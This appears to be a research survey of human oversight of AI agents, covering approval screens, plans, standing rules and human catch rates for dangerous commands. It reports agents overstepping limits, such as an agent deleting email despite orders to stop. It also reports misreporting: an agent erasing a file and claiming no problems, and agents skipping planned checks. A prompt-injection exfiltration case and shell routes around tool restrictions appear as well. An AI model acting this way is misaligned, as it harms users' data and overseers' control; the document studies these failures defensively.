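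Suppose a mailbox agent attempts one harmful deletion in every 10,000 actions, its owner needs 5 seconds to judge each action, and a Blocker needs 120 harmful examples, as in Pong. By the time formula, the owner would have to watch for about 1,670 hours, which is most of a working year. Developers can pool examples from many users, but users disagree about which deletions are harmful. Some coding agents already rely on an automated reviewer that no user trained.

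The triggers for asking for help also transfer unevenly from robots to software agents. A coding agent whose tests keep failing has stalled in much the same way as a robot arm, so it makes sense for it to ask. Overreach, where an agent goes beyond what the user asked for, often involves no stall. An agent that deletes a folder to free up disk space may be making good progress by its own measure, and the action may be neither unfamiliar to it nor likely to fail. To catch overreach, the trigger has to depend on what the action does, such as whether it deletes, sends or pays for something, rather than on how well the agent estimates the task is going.

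## What an approval screen lets a person control

Many office and coding agents already ask for help based on what an action does. They stop at a permission prompt before deleting, sending or paying, and wait for a person to allow or deny the action. The second premise of the case for choice-level feedback is that the interface puts the important choices before the person, and this depends largely on these prompts. But even a well-timed prompt can give the person little control over the outcome.

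### Three conditions for a control point

A control point is a place in an agent's work where a person's input can change what the agent does next. An approval screen has to meet three conditions to count as a control point.

1. Enforcement: the answer changes what the computer executes. After a no, the action doesn't happen. After a yes, the action that happens is the one on the screen.
2. Information: the screen shows what the decision depends on. If the person would allow one action and refuse another, the two must not look the same.
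3. Timing: the answer comes before the effect, or while someone can still fully reverse it.

The agent that tidies a mailbox gives some test cases.

| What happens | Enforcement | Information | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner types "ask me before you delete anything" | Only if the model complies | Depends on what the agent then shows | Only if the model complies |
| The program pauses and asks whether to run cleanup.py | Yes | No, the script could do anything | Yes |
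| The program pauses and lists the 40 messages it will delete | Yes | Yes, if the owner can open them | Yes |
| The agent deletes 40 messages, lists them, and the bin keeps them for 30 days | Yes, the owner can restore them | Yes | Yes, for 30 days |
| The agent sends 40 replies and lists them | No | Yes | No |

The conditions concern the screen and the program behind it. A person can still decide badly at a perfect control point.

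### An instruction is not a limit

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, let an open-source agent called OpenClaw work on her email (posts reproduced in Willison 2026). She asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting messages anyway. She asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to throw away everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of messages to keep. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and killed the processes.

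Reports differ on how much email the agent deleted. Goldman (2026) writes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that it deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports a loss of hundreds of emails.

Yue thinks her instruction dropped out when OpenClaw compressed the earlier conversation to make room, a step called compaction. She said the same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was too big for the model's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. She had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and thought she might have missed one. Whatever the cause, no program checked for her consent before the agent changed the mailbox. As Yan (2026) notes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies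 Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. Afterwards the agent saved a "hard rule" to its memory that it must get approval before acting, but this rule is also text that the model may or may not follow.

Other users have had similar failures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their file access. In 56 of them, the model had not followed an explicit instruction. In 28 of those, the instruction had dropped out of the context, as Yue believes hers did. A better model alone can't solve this, because a model can't follow an instruction that is no longer in its context.

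Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, distinguish "best-effort compliance" from deterministic enforcement, in which ordinary code blocks a forbidden action or holds it until the user answers. Some systems fall between the two. They have a second AI model review each action, so the same action may be allowed one day and blocked the next. Of the 21 research proposals they surveyed, 12 used deterministic enforcement. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four asked for approval at least some of the time, but ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, gave users no way to set permissions for that browser.

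Even an enforced refusal may block less than the person intended. In 77 of the 290 reports, restrictions on an agent's built-in tools didn't apply to commands it ran in the shell, the computer's text interface. An agent that couldn't open a file with its reading tool could still read it with a shell command.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners. One had refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, while debugging. Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Users often want the agent to find another route, such as one that avoids a confidential file, so Salerno and colleagues propose letting people say whether they are refusing one action ("don't read my passwords file") or a whole approach ("don't do anything that needs my password").

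### A harmless step that completes a forbidden whole

Suppose a user has an agent check invoices from several suppliers and allows it to send only the totals to the outside auditor. One supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Later it asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent may send email, and the file name looks ordinary. A file of totals would produce the same approval prompt, so the screen fails the information condition.

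The example comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a better screen helps. The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four approval screens, 20 to each. Every volunteer ruled on 12 requests from an agent handling email, documents or purchases, and half of the requests broke the user's original instruction. Some violations, such as a forbidden recipient, were visible in the request itself, while others, like the invoice file, were visible only when the request was considered together with earlier steps.

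| What the screen showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Questions about the action answered correctly | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
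| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The consequence screen shows the user's instruction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. Just above the buttons, it states the combined effect, in this case that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The statement links to the logged events that support it, and the person decides whether the effect breaks the instruction.

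Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Organising those facts by consequence lowered unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the true effect could be zero. There is somewhat stronger evidence that people decide faster with the consequence screen than with the log. But the consequence screen doubled the median decision time compared with the conventional prompt, and people using it still approved almost a quarter of the forbidden actions.

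The trade-off would look different in ordinary use, where few requests are forbidden. If 1 request in 100 were forbidden and the rates in the table stayed the same, replacing the short description with the consequence screen would stop about 31 more forbidden actions per 10,000 requests. It would also lead people to refuse about 580 more legitimate requests, and it would take roughly 47 more hours if the median times are typical. Hossain and colleagues doubt that the rates would stay the same, because people who rarely see a violation may stop looking for one.

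A statement of consequences must also come from a source other than the agent. Hossain and colleagues use a separate monitor that records what the agent does. Whenever the agent writes a file, the monitor lists the file's inputs and all of their ancestors as its ancestors, so report.csv stays linked to the raw rows however often the agent renames or copies it. A file of totals also has raw rows among its ancestors, so the monitor must check how the agent derived a file as well as what it came from.

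In a separate test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and reported too little evidence for the other 6. It raised false alarms on 5 of 120 legitimate actions. It was less reliable on violations spread over several steps, catching 69 of 80 with complete records but only 51 with partial ones. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the study doesn't show how often people would notice a wrong one. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, they did no better with the consequence screen than with the log, approving 7 of 30 requests with each. A single sentence may be too short to convey such a chain.

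A program that can check the user's rule may not need to ask anyone. When the monitor was used as an automatic gate, one small open model carried out a forbidden action in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. Hossain and colleagues suggest leaving clear cases to the gate and sending people the cases where the monitor lacks evidence.

### Prompts that show commands instead of effects

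Coding agents also make the information condition harder to meet, because they mostly ask people to approve commands. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex asked for approval to run a dense line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched it for both words. It also offered to stop asking for approval of the editing command, which can change other files too.

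Short commands can hide just as much. Approving "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever is in that script. A routine build command can run code from a malicious component, which might read the user's private login key. Zhong and colleagues found that uninformative prompts contributed to the incidents in 31 of the 290 reports. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports show how agents cause damage, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens because people choose what to report publicly.

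The agent often can't supply the missing facts either. In 68 percent of the incidents where its reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In one, it erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred. Checking the finished program is no substitute. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that reading a secret or running a command can have effects that never appear in the code.

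### Staying within permissions but going beyond the task

A permission specifies what an agent may act on, but users usually care about what the agent is meant to do, so an agent can overreach without breaking a rule. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about giving an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, only for it to change others as well. Another found that an agent with full permissions had created extra files and rewritten the project's introductory document.

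People try to judge whether an action fits the task. Salerno and colleagues also surveyed 115 practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 67.3 percent said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't match the task, and 63.6 percent said they checked unexpected requests more carefully. When a prompt names only a command and a folder, people have to remember what they asked for and work out how the action relates to it. Quoting the original request on the screen helps them remember. To work out how the action relates to it, they need to know why the agent proposed the action, and the agent's own explanation may be wrong.

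A broad permission can also mean that no approval screen appears. An agent with access to the whole workspace doesn't have to ask before moving between projects, so the user learns of the move only by checking afterwards.

### Asking after the action but before the effect

In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, nearly everyone was dissatisfied with one task because the agent sent an email without showing it to them first. Participants who wanted to approve emails didn't want to be interrupted while the agent searched their files. A running activity log would be enough for those searches. People can see in the log what the agent has done, but it gives them control only over effects they can still reverse.

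Agents' mistakes often cause permanent damage. Zhong and colleagues found that the damage was partly or wholly unrecoverable in 40 percent of the cases where they could establish whether the user recovered. Another 29 percent took substantial effort to repair, such as restoring from backups.

YoloFS, a proposed file system, lets the user decide whether to keep an agent's changes after seeing them. When the agent runs a command, YoloFS stores the changes separately from the original files and lists which files the agent created, changed or deleted. At the end of the session, the user reviews the list and commits or discards the changes. The agent cannot commit its own work. YoloFS also saves a snapshot after each command, so the agent can go back if it notices a mistake. Reading a secret can't be undone this way, so access to sensitive files still needs approval in advance.

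The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. After seeing the list of changes, the agent reversed the damage in eight cases. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal. In one of those, a script copied the source folder to a new place and then deleted the original. The changes were still provisional, so a user could have rejected them, but the experiment included no real users and doesn't show how many would have noticed the damage.

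On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS averaged 0.4 user decisions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and the success rates were almost identical. YoloFS's method works because files are easy to copy. A program can't send an email provisionally, but it can hold the email in an outbox until the user has read it.

### Editing, redirecting and showing what can be undone

A person who can only approve or reject the agent's proposal can't improve it. If the mailbox agent drafts a good reply with one wrong figure, the owner has to refuse the whole message and explain the problem. *AgentClick* (2026) describes a review layer where a person can edit the agent's proposed emails, plans and code before the agent acts on them. Among commercial tools, the agent framework LangChain lets a person approve, edit or reject each action, and Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back so that the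 person can change the details.

An approval is harder to enforce when the person can edit the action, because the program has to execute the edited version. AgentClick returns the person's corrections to the agent, which has to apply them. A separate check should therefore compare the message that goes out with the one the person approved. Hossain and colleagues build such a check into their gate, which ties an approval to the exact details the person reviewed.

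In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2 percent of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works. Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers found that developers step in when an agent misunderstands the task, chooses an unsuitable approach or changes more than they asked. Redirecting an agent can correct its whole approach, which refusing one command can't do. But the redirection usually reaches the agent as text, so it works only if the agent complies. Yue's messages failed because the agent didn't comply, whereas killing the processes worked because the operating system carried it out. Singapore's guidance on deploying OpenClaw recommends running a kill switch outside the agent, where the agent can't tamper with it.

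Salerno and colleagues also want prompts to state whether an action can be undone, and how. A prompt to delete a file may look the same whether the file has a backup or is the only copy. Irreversible actions could then require a second confirmation. Singapore's government framework for agents lists irreversible actions among those that should require human approval, along with high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. Recovery information has to come from a backup system that the agent can't alter. Zhong and colleagues found a report of an agent inventing recovery steps, and they warn that an agent can delete the folder where Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes, keeps its history.

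### Choices that no approval screen exposes

An approval screen shows the action the agent has chosen, without the alternatives. An owner who lets the agent delete 40 newsletters may never learn that it could have unsubscribed from them instead. The screen also doesn't show omissions. If the agent summarises the morning's mail and leaves out an invoice due that day, the owner misses the payment without seeing a prompt, because the agent has not deleted, sent or paid for anything.

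Agents also make many choices between prompts, such as which messages to read, which of two conflicting statements to believe and what counts as tidying. In the invoice example, the agent went wrong when it followed the supplier's note, several steps before it asked to send anything. A complete log can record that the agent read the note, but not how much the note influenced the model. These choices are harder to follow when an agent delegates to sub-agents. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that users can't really perceive what the sub-agents are doing or what instructions they are using.

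The screen also doesn't expose the training that shaped what the agent tends to propose, or the rule that determines when approval is required. In many products, the developer's default settings require approval for deleting a message but not for moving it to an obscure folder. An owner who disagrees can't object at a prompt, because moving the message doesn't trigger one.

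## Plans, standing rules and questions settled before the agent acts

A mailbox owner who never sees a prompt about moving messages can still decide the matter before the agent starts, by striking that step from the agent's plan, writing a standing rule about it, or answering a question about how to file old mail. One early decision can govern hundreds of later actions, whereas a permission prompt usually governs one, but the owner has to decide before seeing the messages concerned. An early decision also directs the agent only if it settles the later actions and something makes the agent follow it.

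### What people do with plans

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex have a plan mode, in which they edit nothing until the user accepts a list of planned changes. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people check plans more closely and approve many prompts by reflex.

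The two rejection rates don't by themselves show that users pay more attention to plans than to prompts, because plans are probably bad much more often. A plan contains many decisions, any of which may be wrong, while most prompts probably concern routine commands. Suppose users pay equal attention to both, rejecting 80 percent of bad proposals and 1 percent of good ones. They would reject 39 percent of plans if 48 percent of plans were bad, and 3 percent of prompts if 2.5 percent of prompts were bad. Users who reject a plan may also be asking for a better draft rather than refusing. To compare attention directly, researchers would have to plant faults in both plans and prompts and count how many faults users catch in each.

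Rejection rates also differ between products. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) mention in *WAYPOINT* that users of HULA, another coding system that requires plan approval, approved 82 percent of plans. Their own interviews with ten software practitioners suggest that many plans get little attention. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or just approved them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line.

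Even a careful reader may lack the facts to judge a plan. One practitioner described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Others said they mostly checked whether the agent had understood the request, not whether its proposal would work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) found a related problem when 248 people used agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out, but people easily put unwarranted trust in plans that looked plausible.

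Felder and colleagues built Waypoint to make plans easier to question. Its agent must list its assumptions and the evidence for each, the alternatives it rejected, and the tests that will show whether each phase is complete. The user can comment on any passage, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a test. Sixteen participants each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex.

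With Waypoint, participants made 83 separate requests and comments, compared with 54 in ordinary plan mode. More of these concerned what the software should do (15 compared with 7) and how to verify it (20 compared with 6). Reviewing and revising took 18.0 minutes on average, compared with 8.2. Participants were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan, but they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. They made more useful corrections with Waypoint, but their extra confidence is weak evidence that they understood more.

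Human input at this stage can improve the result. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating several coding agents, reports that the share of tests passed rose from 96.5 to 99.75 percent when people reviewed the plans.

### Whether agents keep to approved plans

After the Waypoint study, the researchers had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans without further human help. They then traced 51 checkable requests that participants had added to the plans, using the code, the tests and the record of the agents' actions. The agents fulfilled 42 of the requests.

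| Where the participant made the request | Requests checked | Fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plan mode | 18 | 11 |
| Waypoint | 33 | 31 |

Most failures in ordinary plan mode involved checks on the work. One participant had asked the agent to compare the result with every requirement at the end. The agent wrote this step into the plan, then finished without doing it. Waypoint told the agent to attach evidence for each completed test, which may partly explain its better record, but the two groups of requests also differed in content.

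Ordinary software tests would have missed these failures. All 32 implementations passed every test of the requested feature, including one that left out the planned web and mobile changes. So did 16 implementations that had no plan. To know whether the agent kept to a plan, a user therefore has to compare the work with the plan.

In most coding agents, a plan is text that the model reads, like the instruction that failed to protect Summer Yue's mailbox. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, call such plans "advisory". They studied 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix software faults under a standard four-phase plan or a variation of it. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, patch it and validate the patch. They scored each run as

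compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share it began in the planned sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, so its compliance, the geometric mean of the three, is 0.63.

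Compliance with the plan varied widely between models, which sometimes followed habits from training instead. When the researchers told the agents to patch the fault before reproducing it, Devstral-small often reproduced it first. In a long run, error messages and file contents can also bury the plan. Repeating the plan every five steps improved success rates across the models, though it clearly raised compliance in only one.

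The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and no user had approved these plans, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products. The study does show how following a plan strictly can make an agent fail. Some agents solved a few problems only when they had no plan. With a plan, they had to write a test to reproduce the fault, wrote it incorrectly, and then kept changing the patch to satisfy it.

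In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 6,623 descriptions of agent failures in Reddit posts. In 11.5 percent of these, the agent had departed from the expected course, for example from a plan the user had approved. This is a share of complaints, so it can't show how often agents break plans. A broader category that also includes ignored instructions fell from 31 to 21 percent of the failures over 18 months. Models may have become more obedient, but the share would also fall if other complaints had become more common.

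A program can hold an agent to some kinds of plan. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs laboratory experiments. Before a series begins, a person sees the samples the agent may use, the objective, the budget and the method, and nothing reaches the instrument until the person approves. The agent then works without asking again, while a program checks every submission against the approved limits.

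This works because a program can compare a sample number or a budget with an approved value. A mailbox plan could set similar limits, such as "archive at most 500 messages and delete none". No simple program can check "leave anything important alone", so that part of the plan still depends on the model. An owner who wants an approved plan to bind the agent should therefore write its most important parts as limits a program can check.

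### Standing rules and the pull of "ask"

A standing rule, unlike a plan, applies to every task. Many developers write such rules as ordinary text in a file that the coding agent reads when it starts work. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that agents followed these instructions more often than not, but that they followed some consistently and others almost never.

Yan tested rules that a program enforces. In the study, 113 people in the United States without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had asked for. Each participant used one of three designs.

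- In the first, the participant approved or refused every action.
- In the second, a language model reviewed each action beforehand. It could let the action run or pass it to the participant, but couldn't block it. It let 8 required actions run and passed on the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach.
- In the third, the participant first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

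| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing the rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action, with a 95 percent interval from 8.1 to 32.1. They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules led to about 40 percent fewer prompts than requiring approval for every action. They did not reliably save time over a single day, because people had to write them first. Over weeks of use, the time saved could grow while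 the time spent writing the rules stays the same.

The rules stopped so little mainly because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 participants faced 245 cases of overreach in total. The "never" rules blocked 31, the "allow" rules let 15 through, and the other 199 led to prompts. Participants explicitly approved 133 of those, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that went through.

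Yan describes this as a gap between preference and commitment. Someone who chooses "ask" prefers to decide case by case. A commitment would settle future cases now, so that a persuasive request at a busy moment couldn't change the decision. Before the simulated day, participants had also said how the agent should handle various examples. In 56 cases, someone had answered "never" to an example of overreach but then written an "ask" rule that covered it. They later approved the matching action in 24 of those cases.

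In the private information category, the agent tried to read private data twice. Both attempts were overreach, so committing to "never" in advance would have blocked them without stopping any required work. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 then let the agent read their private messages. But participants couldn't have known that no legitimate request would come. The other three categories each included required actions, which a firm "never" would have blocked.

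It is less clear why people approved more overreach under their own rules than in the other designs, since the prompts used the same wording. Selection may be part of the explanation, because someone inclined to refuse could write a "never" rule, and those refusals would no longer appear among the answers to prompts. But selection can't explain the whole difference. Even with the automatic decisions included, 60 percent of overreach went through under the rules, compared with 40 percent when people approved every action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel protected, or perhaps seeing fewer harmless actions changed how they judged the rest. The designs differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations and doesn't show that writing rules itself makes people careless.

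Yan also recruited some participants later and assigned all of them to the rules. Leaving them out makes the gap with approval of every action slightly larger, at 25.0 points, so they don't explain the result. A more serious limitation is that the session took about 11 minutes and nobody's money or messages were at risk. Participants reported high control in all three designs, which suggests that feeling in control is a poor guide to how much overreach a design stops.

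People might be more willing to commit to narrower rules. Yan suggests that after a user has repeatedly approved messages to one recipient, the system could offer an "allow" rule for that recipient and keep asking about new ones. An interface could also show which actions an "ask" rule would send back to the user. These proposals still need testing, and rules can also be too permissive, like the very broad "allow" rules that many programmers write.

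A firm rule also depends on a program that can recognise the actions it covers. Yan's participants didn't face this problem, because every action had a fixed category. In a separate test, a language model classified 120 software tools by their names and descriptions, and Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules missed 14 percent of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses only to 11 percent, because the model was confident about many of its mistakes.

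### Turning a vague request into a series of questions

People often can't write a good rule or correct a plan because they don't know which decisions the task involves. Someone who asks for "a recipe-sharing website" may have no opinion on user accounts or page speed until someone asks. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-step method meant to draw out such preferences before the agent builds anything.

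1. A model splits the request into a tree. For a website, the main branches are the product overview, core functions, general requirements such as security, business rules and the user's experience. Each leaf is a smaller topic, such as how to display the recipes.
2. At the next open leaf, the model asks closed questions, which the user answers by choosing or ranking options. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know".
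3. The model summarises the answers and adds them to a store of the user's preferences.
4. It revises the rest of the tree to fit those preferences, then returns to step 2 until no leaf remains open.
5. A model writes a specification from everything in the store.

To test this, Zhou and colleagues had language models write a detailed specification for each of 37 real websites and divide it into separate requirements. This specification stood for what the user wanted. A simulated user who knew the hidden specification made a short, vague request and answered the questions. Another language model then judged what share of the hidden requirements appeared in the new specification. With 50 requirements, a score of 0.554 would mean that the new specification contained about 28 of them.

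| Model writing the specification | Coding tool, no questions | Free dialogue | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest relative gain, 54 percent over free dialogue. But free dialogue was a weak baseline, since Gemini did better when it asked nothing. Gemini's gain over the coding tool was 19 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the score rose only from 0.597 with Claude Code to 0.618, even though Claude Code worked from the vague request alone. The benefit of asking questions therefore depends heavily on how well the model already predicts what people want.

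Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated users. On a test set of 272 exchanges, the simulated user's answers agreed with those of human annotators 67.7 percent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 72.2 percent of the time. That makes the simulation a fair stand-in for someone following a given specification. One real non-expert also worked through ten cases, and the scores rose as they gave more answers. But the researchers supplied the requirements, so the test doesn't show how well the method draws out a person's own wishes.

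### Training the questioner on people's answers

Zhou and colleagues used the answers both to make decisions about the website at runtime and to train the model that asks the questions. For each series of questions, the model's reward was the negative of the share that the user answered with "don't care". If the user gave that answer to two of eight questions, the reward was −0.25.

They then tried adding rewards from an evaluator that compared the stored preferences and the final specification with the hidden specification. All training used simulated users and only the first two branches of the tree, but the scores below cover all five. Two other models revised the tree and wrote the specification during training, and the last column gives the results when GPT-5 did both.

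| Training of the questioner | Same helper models as in training | GPT-5 as helper |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Reward from the user's answers | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Rewards from the user and the evaluator | 0.56 | 0.66 |

User feedback alone helped only slightly. With the original helper models, scores fell on two of the three branches left out of training, though this did not happen with GPT-5. The evaluator's rewards helped more, but they require a specification of what the user wants, which a real user lacks. The trained questioner also asked fewer questions, which saves people time if the omitted questions were unnecessary.

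A questioner earns the maximum reward of 0 if the user never answers "don't care", however few topics it raises. It could therefore do well by asking only about matters that nearly everybody has an opinion on. A dull question about backups might prevent a disaster, but asking it risks a penalty. Avoiding such questions is a possible form of reward hacking, although Zhou and colleagues did not report finding it.

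### Who writes the options

A person who answers closed questions controls only what the options cover. Like an approval screen, a list of options can leave out what the person wants most. If an agent handling newsletters offers only archiving and deleting, an owner who would rather unsubscribe may choose archiving as the better of the two, but the agent has already ruled out the best result. The agent could also steer the owner towards deletion, without overruling them, by offering it beside something worse.

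If the model's options leave out a requirement, the final specification can leave it out too, as one real exchange in the paper by Zhou and colleagues shows. The user wanted a tool that monitors the speed of a website. The model asked how sensitive the alerts should be, how to define "slow" and which regions to cover. The user answered "recommended" to the first two and chose global coverage for the third. The hidden specification also called for a command-line tool and a way for other programs to connect, but none of the options in the published exchange mentioned these, and they were missing from the final specification.

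The two "recommended" answers also left the decision with the model. This may be reasonable for someone who doesn't know how to define a slow website, but a record of the exchange should show it as delegation. Common design advice encourages this kind of answer. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to offer few options, list the most likely first and, where appropriate, select it in advance. This saves effort when the prediction is right, but it also means a hurried person's answer may reflect the system's prediction more than what the person wants.

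Adding "other" to every list only partly fixes this. In another exchange, about a university website, the model offered "other", but the user picked only from the listed goals. People can use "other" only if they already know what is missing, and the method is meant to help people who don't. A second model or a checklist from an independent source could propose options the agent left out. Waypoint's list of rejected alternatives also helps, but it can include only alternatives the agent considered.

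A written plan restricts the user less than closed questions do, because the user can add something that isn't in it. One participant in the Waypoint study asked the agent to keep deleted bookmarks for 30 days and show how many days remained, and the finished software did so. But the user has to read the plan and think of the addition, which is much harder for a beginner than answering closed questions. Standing rules also limit the user to preset options. In Yan's experiment, the researcher wrote the four categories, and participants had no rule for the five actions outside them.

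In the tree method, early answers also shape the later menus. If the mailbox owner says at the start that the account is for work, the model may remove the branch about family mail, and the owner never gets to choose whether to keep a child's school reports. Zhou and colleagues warn that accumulated preferences can amplify an early misunderstanding in this way. An owner could catch the mistake by looking at the removed branches, but the method as described doesn't require the owner's approval to remove them.

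## How well people judge what agents do

The third premise of the case for choice-level feedback is that people judge an agent's choices well. But a mailbox owner who is asked the right question at the right time can still give the wrong answer. Judgement quality is how reliably an overseer tells good actions from bad ones, and an overseer can err by approving a bad action or rejecting a good one.

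| | Overseer refuses | Overseer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Bad action | Caught | Missed |
| Good action | Wrongly refused (false alarm) | Allowed |

The catch rate is the share of bad actions that the overseer refuses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good actions they refuse. Neither rate means much alone, because an overseer can get a perfect catch rate by refusing everything or avoid false alarms by approving everything. An overseer who answers at random has the same rate for both, so the gap between the two rates is a simple measure of judgement.

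An approval rate reveals neither of them. Suppose the mailbox agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are bad.

| Overseer | Bad actions caught | Good actions refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20 | 0 | 98% |
| Mediocre | 10 | 10 | 98% |
| Refuses 2% at random | 0.4 on average | 19.6 on average | 98% |

Only a test with planted bad actions can show how well people judge what an agent does. Claude Code's users reject 3 percent of permission prompts, but that rate doesn't measure how well they judge.

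### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one routine permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

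Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The automated classifier that reviews commands in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to fill in the table.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

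If a person had checked every command in addition to the classifier, the number blocked would have risen from 937 to 943. The testers caught 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 percent of those it let through. Six additional commands are too few to be sure, but there is no sign that people make up for what the classifier misses.

The testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed level. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed these commands, since even fresh testers missed five in six. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so the testers who saw it late may also have differed in other ways, such as how fast they clicked.

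The catch rate in real use could be higher. The testers had no project of their own to protect, while a developer may look harder at a command that could erase a week's work. Developers also know their own code, so they are more likely to notice a strange command. But the rate could also be lower, because people tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and real dangerous commands are often less obvious than the ones in the test.

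Anthropic published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it was arguing for its own product. It didn't report how often the testers refused routine commands in those sessions, or how often the classifier blocked them. If the testers refused 3 percent of routine prompts, as Claude Code's users do, their refusal rate for harmful commands was about 11 points higher. The classifier's 89 percent would be much less impressive if it also blocked many harmless commands, but one customer, Gusto, reported a block in about 10 percent of sessions, which suggests that it doesn't.

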